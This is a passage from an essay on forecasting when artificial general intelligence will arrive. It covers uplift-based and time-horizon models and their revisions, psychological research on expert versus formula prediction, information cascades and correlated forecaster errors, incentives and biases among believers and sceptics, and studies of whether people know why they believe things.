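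By August they thought the time horizon had serious weaknesses as an input, since nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight instead to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of this model has three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The wait is therefore

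5 × log₂[(20 − 1)/(2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months,

which leads to May 2028. Present uplift is hard to measure, but the answer doesn't depend on it very much. If AI speeds programmers up by only 4%, the lowest figure in a METR study, the wait is 44 months. If it makes them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported on average in April, the wait is 13 months. The more important assumption is that uplift will keep growing exponentially, and changing the three inputs does nothing to test that.

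The full model has many more inputs, and each member of the team adjusts its output by judgement. Their final forecasts for the Automated Coder in August 2026 assumed that nobody would deliberately slow progress:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
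| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are only about two years apart, but Lifland's 90% date is forty years later than Kokotajlo's. Part of the difference comes from informal corrections. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model, but thought this too confident and reduced it to 60%. Lifland allowed extra time for mistakes nobody had noticed yet. Lifland had made the same correction to the 2025 model, choosing 2030 for a superhuman coder instead of the model's median of December 2028, and in August 2026 the later date still looked like the better one.

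It stopped looking better three months later, when METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The team has moved its date for fully automated AI research to 2027 and now gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

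In August the team had been somewhat encouraged that time horizons, uplift and company revenue all led to similar dates. But this agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs for all three, and all three fed into the same larger model. He chose the inputs before working out the results, though the team acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views without noticing.

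### What research on judgement suggests

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as whether a parolee would reoffend or how well a student would do at college. In nearly all of them, a simple formula did at least as well as the experts. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, found much the same across 136 studies. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in a third to a half of the studies. Experts were substantially better in only 6–16%.

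Even a formula that gives every relevant factor the same weight can beat experts, as Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). One reason is that people may judge the same case differently at different times. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) extended the comparison to world politics, where simple rules such as projecting the recent trend did better than most of the experts.

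These results apply to parts of an AGI model, such as spending on chips and the price of computing power, which have long records and which Cotra projected fairly well. The results apply much less to the date of AGI itself, because researchers could test a parole formula on thousands of prisoners but have no previous AGI on which to test an AGI formula. Many inputs to an AGI formula are also expert judgements, so comparing it with an informal judgement means comparing two kinds of judgement.

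Breaking a question into parts has a more mixed record. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by multiplying estimates of their parts. Estimating the parts helped when the quantity was extremely large and uncertain, because people with no feel for a number in the billions may have some feel for its components. For more ordinary quantities, it often made the answer worse. The computing power needed for AGI is the kind of quantity for which it helped, but a probability is not, because it must lie between 0 and 1.

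Multiplying probabilities does correct one common mistake. Maya Bar-Hillel reported in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973) that most people would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the marble each time, than on drawing one from a bag that is half red, although the seven draws have only a 48% chance of success. People therefore tend to be too confident that every step in a long series of likely steps will happen, which supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

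But listing possibilities can also push an estimate up. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked people for the probability that a randomly chosen death had natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. A forecaster who lists everything that must go right for AGI will probably reach a lower figure than one who lists every way it might come about, even if both know the same facts.

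In a small comparison from AI forecasting, neither method was clearly more accurate. In January 2026, METR's long-run trend implied that the time horizon would be a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, used her judgement to raise this to 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. In March, impressed by a new model, she guessed over 100 hours. METR's figure in November was about 40 hours. The trend forecast was about half that figure, Cotra's first forecast was a little closer, and her second was at least two and a half times too high.

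### Is any number warranted?

Some people reject both methods. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. An insurer who covers thousands of houses against fire faces risk, because past fires show how often fires happen. Under uncertainty there is no class of similar cases to count, and so, on a strict reading of Knight, no probability to estimate. If AGI falls under this "Knightian" uncertainty, an estimate of 60% has no better basis than an estimate of 6%.

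titotal takes a position close to this. The critique of the AI 2027 model offers no alternative because any alternative "would probably also be very shaky", and titotal thinks that precise yearly forecasts mainly make people overconfident. The advice is to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty and to avoid any that would be disastrous if the forecast were wrong.

Lifland replies in AI Futures Notes that people can't avoid acting on some view of the date. Law school, for example, costs a lot at first and pays off over a whole career, so it makes less sense if AGI is near. Suppose a student would gain a net $600,000 from a full career in law and lose $200,000 if AGI cut the career short. Enrolling makes financial sense only if the chance of early AGI is below 75%. A student who cares only about the money and enrols is acting as if the chance is below that, even if they have never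 estimated it.

This reply is right but proves less than it may seem to. Enrolling shows only that the student puts the chance below 75%, and the student would make the same choice at 5% or at 70%. A decision shows limits on a person's probability rather than a single value, and the person may have only a range. Someone whose range for AGI by 2076 runs from 35% to 80% can decide many practical questions but can't say whether AGI by then is more likely than not.

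"Extreme uncertainty" is also too vague to guide a plan. Lifland points out that it could mean giving AGI an equal chance in each of the next thousand years, which would put the probability by 2076 at only 5%. It could also mean giving some weight to what AI companies' executives expect, which would make the probability much higher. Following titotal's advice therefore requires a rough idea of which dates are plausible.

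Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would matter enormously. This works well when preparing is a much smaller burden than the disaster would be, but less well when preparing for one future means giving up another, as with the student's choice of career. The planners also need some sense of probability to decide which scenarios are plausible.

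Whether or not we accept Knight's distinction, it supports neither side. Astral Codex Ten complains that many people go from "nobody can know" to "so things will stay normal", although the uncertainty could equally mean that AGI is closer than the models indicate. If no probability is warranted, calling AGI by 2076 unlikely is as unjustified as calling it likely.

### What a model adds

Other people can find mistakes in a written model. Nostalgebraist could question Cotra's figure for algorithms because she had published it and admitted that she had hardly studied it. titotal could find a programming error in the AI 2027 model because the code was public. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* (2025), a reply that accepts much of titotal's critique, describes setting that model's chance of accelerating growth to nearly zero. None of these checks is possible when someone says only that AGI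 feels about twenty years away.

People can also check a model's predictions before AGI arrives. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Such scores depend on what is measured. By November the team thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario, while Naam calculated that the scenario's task lengths were more than a hundred times what OpenAI and Google see in their own work.

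When a prediction fails, forecasters can use their model to respond systematically. After METR's estimate in November, Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress as much as METR's figures implied. In those runs, the median date for surpassing human AI researchers was February 2027. They then kept only the runs that also matched a much smaller speedup in May, and the date moved later. They didn't adopt either result outright, because the model had just been wrong and they could not yet say why. Simpler projections of recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

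Calculation can also bring out consequences that are hard to see by judgement alone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress at Anthropic:

1. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
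2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. The easiest improvements go first, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. The present speed-up is therefore probably about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff estimate it at about twelvefold. Self-reports are unreliable and each step of the calculation is rough, but few people would have guessed that doubling the pace of progress requires the work to go around ten times faster.

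A modeller can still choose inputs that lead to a comfortable answer. A commenter on Alexander's review suggested that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's date in advance, and that if her figure for algorithms had been right, she would have adjusted another input. Alexander replied at Astral Codex Ten that she had used the only suitable study, which left her little freedom. The commenter answered that she must have had some, because her 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none was a simple increase in the algorithms figure. Neither could prove the point, but they could at least argue about particular inputs.

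The models help least with the part of the question that matters most for 2076, which is whether today's methods lack something essential. Biological anchors assumes that enough computing power, with steadily improving algorithms, will produce AGI. The uplift model assumes that AI's help to programmers will keep growing. If those assumptions hold, AGI arrives well within fifty years on almost any reasonable inputs. If something essential is missing, the formulas give very little indication of how long it will take to find. Lifland's 10% chance that even an Automated Coder will not arrive until after October 2070 has to cover that possibility, and it came partly from informal adjustments to the model's output.

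## What besides evidence leads people to believe or disbelieve it?

Many people have a view about AGI because they heard a date from someone they trust, work with colleagues who assume AGI is coming, or would prefer one answer to the other. These influences affect people who doubt that AGI will arrive by 2076 as well as people who expect it. There is fairly good evidence that deference and selection shape forecasts, but claims about people's motives rest more on anecdote.

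### Relying on other people's dates

Deference means adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without checking their reasons. The October 2022 internet forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* warned that people might be treating each other's predicted dates as independent opinions when nearly all of them came from the same ten or so people. That number was a guess, so the post invited readers to take a survey about whom they relied on.

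Ninety-one people answered, and each could name up to three sources. The most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own judgement, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Next were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named about twice as often as anyone below them. The organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions, and grouped them under the name Open Philanthropy.

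Anyone could take the survey, so the respondents may not be typical even of the forum's readers. The organisers did not ask how much weight people gave to each source, or say how much checking people had to do before they could count a borrowed opinion as their own. Respondents may also have exaggerated their independence, since people in that circle admired those who had their own views.

A mistake in one forecast can spread to the people who rely on it. In 2022, Cotra's model still assumed that algorithms would improve far more slowly than they have. Anyone who took a date from Cotra also took on that error, probably without knowing that the model made this assumption.

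One commenter on the post remembered asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they expected a certain advance in AI very soon. They said that smart people they trusted had told them. The commenter asked some of those sources, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The advance came about a year later, as predicted, but the dozen people had been repeating what was largely one man's opinion.

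People can defer to someone without noticing it. Another commenter pointed out that when someone says AGI is ten years away for certain technical reasons, listeners may think the reasons persuaded them when they just trusted the speaker. The speaker may also have left out counterarguments they know.

Late in 2024 Kaj Sotala, who had worked with Armstrong on the collection of old predictions, complained that people who expected AGI within about five years often gave weak reasons. They said only that they had thought about it a lot, that people at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to believe it, or that it felt right given recent progress. Sotala asked for the strongest arguments, and readers supplied some detailed ones, including one that extrapolated benchmark scores and then estimated how long AI would take to gain the abilities that the benchmarks leave out. The belief seems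 to have spread to people who didn't know these better arguments. But this was one person's impression, and it concerned much bolder forecasts than AGI within fifty years.

People can also move away from the opinion of someone they distrust. A commenter on the same 2022 post suggested that when Gary Marcus says deep learning cannot lead to AGI, some people in AI safety become more confident that it will. Similarly, someone who dislikes technology executives could become more doubtful about AGI each time one of them announces it.

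### How a cascade forms

Deference can lead a whole group to reach the same conclusion from very little evidence, even if everyone in it reasons sensibly. Economists call this an information cascade. Suppose each person in a long line privately studies some evidence about AGI, which points to the right answer two times in three. They then take turns saying publicly whether AGI is likely by 2076.

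1. Maya's evidence points to yes, so she says yes.
2. Noah can tell what Maya's evidence was. His own also points to yes, and he says yes. If it had pointed to no, the two pieces would have cancelled out, and he would have gone with his own.
3. Olga's evidence points to no. But she can work out that Maya and Noah both had evidence for yes, which outweighs hers, so she says yes.
4. Peter learns nothing from Olga, because she would have said yes whatever her evidence was. He is in the same position as she was and says yes too, as does everyone after him.

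A thousand people may now agree because of what two of them saw. If each person's evidence points the right way two-thirds of the time, a cascade like this settles on the wrong answer one time in five. The first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, the next two people start afresh, so right cascades are four times as common as wrong ones. If the first hundred people had shared their evidence instead of only their conclusions, the majority of it would have pointed the right way more than 99.9% of the time.

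Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested whether people follow others' guesses against their own evidence in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They secretly chose one of two urns. One held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*. Each student heard all the earlier guesses, drew a ball in private, put it back and announced a guess about which urn it was. Correct guesses earned money. Cascades, in which students followed the earlier guesses over their own draw, formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made one possible, and some led students to the wrong urn. Some students trusted their own draw even when the earlier guesses should have outweighed it.

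A complete cascade is less likely in discussions of AGI than in this experiment, because forecasters can explain their reasons, new evidence keeps arriving, and a probability gives more information than a yes or no. Someone who moves from 30% to 55% after talking to colleagues can report both numbers, and some forecasters deliberately publish a figure close to what they would believe if they ignored everyone else's opinions. But many people report only a final date, and their listeners can't tell how much of it is based on other people's opinions.

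### What the agreement of fifty people is worth

Even people who never copy each other can make the same mistake, because they have read the same papers or trust the same measurements. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if one person's error tells us nothing about another's and 1 if everyone makes exactly the same error. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors that correlate at ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

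*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

forecasters whose errors are independent. With fifty forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to

50/(1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 2.

Averaging forecasts cancels out only the errors that differ from one forecaster to another. If half the variation in forecasters' errors comes from a shared source, that half remains however many forecasters join the group. The table shows how many independent forecasters a group of each size is equivalent to.

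| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 50 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even at a correlation of 0.1, the 2,778 researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed would be worth only about ten independent ones. A different kind of forecaster therefore adds more than another of the same kind. Fifty forecasters who all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another are worth about two independent ones. If they instead form two groups of twenty-five, with the same correlation inside each group and none between the groups, they are worth nearly four.

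Nobody knows how strongly forecasters' errors about AGI are correlated, because we can't measure those errors until AGI arrives, but there are signs that the correlation is well above zero. Moravec based his 1988 forecast on the growth of computing power. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge cited that forecast in a 1993 essay, Ray Kurzweil popularized the method in a 2005 book, and similar extrapolations influenced Shane Legg before he helped found DeepMind. Because the four relied largely on the same method, their views are not four independent pieces of evidence.

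Forecasters can also agree on a date that is too late because they share an error. Experts, superforecasters and the public agreed with one another, but all underestimated AI progress over the eighteen months that Todd examined.

### Who enters the field, and whose guesses get repeated

Optimists about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and within the field, people who think AGI is near are more likely to specialise in it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compares public predictions and finds that the typical AGI specialist expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the typical researcher in other areas of AI. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that in 2015 the predictions of the most optimistic members of the two groups were only about five years apart, but those of the least optimistic were at least sixty years apart. We would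 expect roughly this pattern if people who think AGI is very distant rarely choose to work on it.

Besides selection, AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* suggests the planning fallacy as a possible explanation, which is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. Or the specialists may know more, and other researchers may take time to catch up. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so two decades is closer to an upper limit on the effect of selection than an estimate of it. The samples were also small, with 13 statements by AGI specialists and 16 by other AI researchers since 2000.

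Selection also affects which forecasts reach the public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it because it is relevant to their subject, and the other five have no reason to. The median published prediction will then fall in the 2020s, although the median of all ten writers' expectations is 2050.

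Collections of public forecasts can overrepresent people who expect AGI soon. Kurzweil once bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. An early collection of forecasts included Kurzweil's side of the bet but left out Kapor's prediction that it would take longer. People also tend to say publicly what they think others don't already believe, and to talk more about a danger ten years away than one a century away. AI Impacts estimated the total effect by comparing public statements with surveys, where people answer because someone asked them. The dates in the public statements were earlier by less than a decade. That difference is too small to change whether someone expects AGI within fifty years, unless their date is already close to 2076.

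Sceptics may also be missing from the record because they seldom give numbers. People who think the question is silly do not usually estimate a date. A reader of *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a survey of published forecasts, pointed out that people in the circles that discuss AGI most are far more likely than sceptics to give one.

The people who answer a question can also change over time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* points out that a group's forecast may move even though none of its members has changed their mind. Suppose five members of a forecasting website predict AGI in 2040 and five predict it in 2080, so the median is 2060. If three of those who predict 2080 lose interest and stop forecasting, the median becomes 2040.

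A date can even spread after its author has given it up. Kokotajlo, whose views *AI 2027* represents, had a median forecast of 2027 when work on the scenario began. His median moved to 2028 before it was published, but changing the year would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft. Most people who have heard of the scenario know the year in its title but don't know that his median was already later.

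### Money and status

The leaders of AI companies have an incentive to give early dates for AGI, since they need to attract investors, customers and staff. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* lists this among the weaknesses of their forecasts, but adds that the leaders know the technology well and have the best view of the next generation of systems. Money could affect what they say without anyone lying. An executive who has spent ten years telling investors that AGI is close has spent much of that time looking for reasons to believe it. People who never believed it mostly took other jobs, so they aren't among the leaders making forecasts.

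Money also influences what counts as AGI. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. A very popular product could meet that definition without being able to do most intellectual work.

Several critics argue that the AI industry itself produces this belief. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. In a passage that appears in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he argues that this inevitability comes from choices about funding, attention and legitimacy, and that we should ask who benefits when people believe in it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues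 that those who talk most about AGI's danger to humanity's survival have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

These arguments identify a motive but don't show how much it changes people's beliefs. One test would be whether researchers predict later dates for AGI after they leave a company and sell their shares. Nobody seems to have tested this systematically, and single cases don't settle it. Geoffrey Hinton began to warn publicly about AI in 2023, after leaving Google, so a salary there can't explain his warnings, though his long career in neural networks could still have influenced them.

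Companies have a financial motive to persuade people that AGI is close, but almost none to persuade them merely that it will arrive within fifty years, because an investor who wants a return within ten years would not profit from AGI that arrives in 2070.

Status also influences beliefs outside the companies. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* says that it had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines and to have an answer ready, and warns that people who talk mostly to each other may drift towards the same date for no good reason. Someone who says 2070 may seem out of touch in a group where most people say 2030, though 2030 may seem naive in a university economics department.

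### Hope, fear and the comparison with religion

Some people hope that AGI will cure diseases, end poverty or let them live much longer, and others fear that it will kill everyone. Either feeling can make the subject hard to stop thinking about. Hope of rescue from death does not seem to determine when people expect AGI. Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them, and the data didn't support it. Fear, though, could make people focus on the earliest date they can't rule out.

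Yudkowsky's history shows that either hope or fear can accompany the belief that superintelligence is coming. *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026) recounts that he wrote as a teenager that the pursuit of superintelligence was "the Interim Meaning of Life", and later turned radically against AI. He still believed that superintelligence was coming, which suggests that hope alone did not sustain the belief. But he had a large personal stake in the subject both before and after the change.

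Shullenberger compares Silicon Valley to the "burned-over district", a part of New York State where one religious revival followed another in the early nineteenth century, and thinks the rivalry between AI companies resembles a feud between sects. The vocabulary has also become religious. AP News' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025) likens Hinton to "a modern-day prophet". Ilya Sutskever used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" when he was OpenAI's chief scientist.

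In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares in detail popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both describe a present in which people are trapped by their limits, expect a new world to replace it, and promise new bodies to the people who will live there. For Moravec, this means copying minds into machines. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, concludes that today's warnings about AI are no different from earlier prophecies, and are more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties than as a guide to policy.

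In MIT Technology Review, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025) argues that the idea is vague enough to survive any disappointment, that its believers think they can see something the rest of the world is missing, and that they choose a new date when the old one passes. Another critic listed ways belief in AGI by 2030 could survive past that year. People could call whatever exists by then AGI, set a later date, or credit campaigners with delaying it.

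Believers reply that any forecast of an enormous change will sound like prophecy, whether or not it is correct. A physicist who said in 1940 that a single bomb could destroy a city would have sounded like a prophet. Believers also point out that religious predictions usually involve something supernatural, while AGI would break no known law of physics. Many of them also publish definitions and probabilities and change them when evidence arrives, which few prophets do. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates both later and earlier, and have paid a critic for finding their mistakes.

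The last reply is a good one for forecasters who work in this way, but it doesn't cover everyone. An executive who announces that AGI has arrived without defining it fits Heaven's description fairly well. And although a forecast for 2030 will soon be tested, people could believe one for 2076 for decades without risking embarrassment.

Geraci's parallels are too specific for the resemblance to be only a matter of tone, but it is harder to show that the religious pattern causes the belief. Vinge and Kurzweil may have borrowed an old story because it was familiar, or they may have reached their conclusion from the growth of computing power and then described it in dramatic language. Many surveyed researchers also expect AGI but neither paradise nor the end of the world.

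### Motives for disbelief

Turing thought that feelings also led people to reject the idea of thinking machines. In 1950 he answered what he called the "heads in the sand" objection: "The consequences of machines thinking would be too ...", so we should hope and believe that they can't. He said that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the subject at all. He expected it to be especially strong among intellectuals, because they value thinking more highly than other people do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought consolation would be a more suitable response than refutation.

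Religion can also lead people to disbelieve. The first objection on Turing's list was that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to machines. Someone who holds this view has a reason to reject AGI that no benchmark result could change, although a machine might do all intellectual work without thinking in the religious sense.

People can be attached to human uniqueness without being religious. In *The AI Effect*, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human qualities as more essential to being human than other participants did. This is direct evidence that news about AI can change what people think makes humans special. But the participants made no forecasts, so the study doesn't show that this attachment leads people to predict later dates for artificial general intelligence.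 It could do so indirectly if people respond to each AI success by deciding that real intelligence must be something else.

Professional caution also influences what people believe. When AI fell out of favour after the disappointments of the 1980s, some computer scientists avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of seeming like dreamers, as John Markoff reported in the New York Times in 2005. People still quote Simon's failed forecast more than sixty years later, but hardly anyone will remember who said in 2024 that AI would need another thirty years to solve a famous mathematical problem. If only forecasts that prove too early damage a reputation, a careful academic will lean towards a late date. The commenter who thought social pressure had settled Cotra's date suspected something similar.

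Other sceptics have professional stakes in the answer. A translator, mathematician or programmer who accepts that AGI is coming must also accept that a skill built over twenty years may lose most of its value. A critic who has built a career on deep learning's failings would lose standing if deep learning led to AGI, much as an executive would if it did not. Researchers who work on rival methods have a similar interest. The academics Field and colleagues interviewed may also have had something to gain from being more sceptical than company researchers.

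Selection affects the sceptics too. Economists and election forecasters who become convinced that AGI is near may leave their fields to work on AI safety. Those who remain will then be more sceptical on average, even if none of them has changed their mind.

The most widespread influence is probably the habit of expecting the future to resemble the present. People are especially bad at imagining steady percentage growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed people the start of a rapidly growing series of numbers and asked them to continue it by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Someone who judges AI's future by how much it changed last year could make the same mistake.

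Assuming that the future will be like the present is usually a good habit, since most years do resemble the year before, and simple rules that project the recent past often beat experts. The habit doesn't always favour disbelief, because a person can assume either that AI's abilities will stay about the same or that they will keep improving at the same rate. Someone who makes the first assumption expects the best systems to be handling week-long software tasks in December 2027, as they do now. Someone who assumes that METR's measure of task length will keep doubling every 3.6 months expects them to be handling tasks ten times as long.

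## Should a belief be distrusted because of how it arose, or because its reasons came later?

A belief that began with a friend's remark or a wish can still be true, and a reason found years later can be as good as one that came first. Origin and timing matter when they show that a person would have held the belief, or found equally persuasive reasons for it, even if it were false. People can't always tell whether this applies to them, because they are often wrong about why they believe things.

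### Do people know why they believe things?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have made a difference when the interviewer asked.

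People also make this mistake about how they solved a problem. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold both at once, and asked people to tie the ends together. The solution was to set one cord swinging. A hint about swinging the cord helped people find it, but another hint, in which Maier twirled a weight on a cord, did not. Nisbett and Wilson recount that everyone who saw the useless hint first said it had helped and the useful one had played no part.

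In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a baby drowns. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people infer plausible causes for their judgements, as an outsider would, rather than observing the real ones, and so are right only when the real cause is also plausible.

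Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in their studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stocking study, objects that introspection is about how a person decides, not what caused that process. A shopper could report accurately how she compared the stockings without knowing why the comparison favoured the right-hand pair. That is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what caused their belief.

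Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, developed a way to identify individuals who gave reasons that could not be their real ones. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked the person to explain why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence and detail as their real ones. Some praised features that only the rejected face had.

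A more recent experiment suggests that people notice more than they admit. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes 41 people who chose between photographs on a computer and were shown the one they hadn't chosen in eight of thirty rounds. They reported 56% of the swaps immediately, and the total rose to 92% when the experimenters revealed the trick and asked which rounds had been false. Among 23 other people who chose between faces, the total was 72%. People's pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems less reliable, so trust in the experimenter may explain why some swaps go unreported.

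These results are reassuring about whether people know what they chose, but not about the reasons they give. Ten of the 41 people never reported a swap during the experiment, though they identified most of the swaps afterwards. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. People can evidently give a fluent reason for a choice even when they know it isn't theirs.

People know their reasons for some choices well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and traffic noise. Afterwards people said how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these answers with what the choices implied. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in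 a study of films. People also described their own decisions more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices.

The renters had a list of every factor that could matter, while the shoppers were influenced by one they would never have listed. A believer in AGI is probably in both situations. Someone who has compared METR's trend with surveys of researchers can probably say which influenced them more, but may have no idea how much it influenced them that everyone at lunch took AGI for granted.

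### Do wishes choose the reasons?

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes wanting to be accurate from wanting to reach a particular conclusion. On Kunda's account, people who want a particular conclusion search their memory for facts that support it, and accept it only if they find enough to persuade an impartial observer. A student who hopes to succeed at university may remember past successes more easily than failures, and then think of reasons why their personality suits academic work. The search seems objective to the student, who doesn't notice what it left out.

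Evidence therefore limits how much people's wishes can shape their beliefs. If computers still struggled to play draughts, hope alone would hardly convince anyone that AGI was coming by 2030. But the evidence on whether AGI will arrive by 2076 is mixed enough to support a respectable case for either answer, so wishes can strongly influence which one people believe.

It is hard to prove that a wish is responsible for a particular belief. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, point out that people usually want their existing beliefs to be true, so a wish and an earlier belief would produce the same behaviour. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experiments often can't establish that motives are the cause.

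Suppose Leila and Viktor both dismiss a report that AI progress has stalled. Leila dismisses it because she hopes that AGI will find a cure for her father's illness. Viktor has no such hope, but he has seen ten measurements that show rapid progress, and he thinks a mistake in the report is more likely than a sudden stop. Only Leila is using motivated reasoning. Viktor's extra suspicion is sensible if he judged the ten measurements fairly, but it compounds his error if he did not.

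Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that tried to separate the influence of people's wishes from that of their earlier beliefs. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, and only some of them knew its result. Both their wishes and their earlier beliefs biased their judgements. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on forecasts of AGI, so an AI executive's optimism might come from money, from an honest belief formed years ago, or from both.

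### Having a reason and believing for that reason

It is a mistake to conclude that a belief is false solely because of how it arose. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy. A child who learns from a comic book that the Earth goes round the Sun is still right. But learning how a belief arose can take away a person's reason for holding it. If you read the time from a station clock and then learn that the clock stopped last week, you should no longer be confident about the time, although the clock may happen to be right.

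Often the cause of a belief is also a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory explains the belief and supports it. Similarly, "you only expect AGI because you saw what the new models can do" is no criticism, because what the models can do is also a reason to expect AGI.

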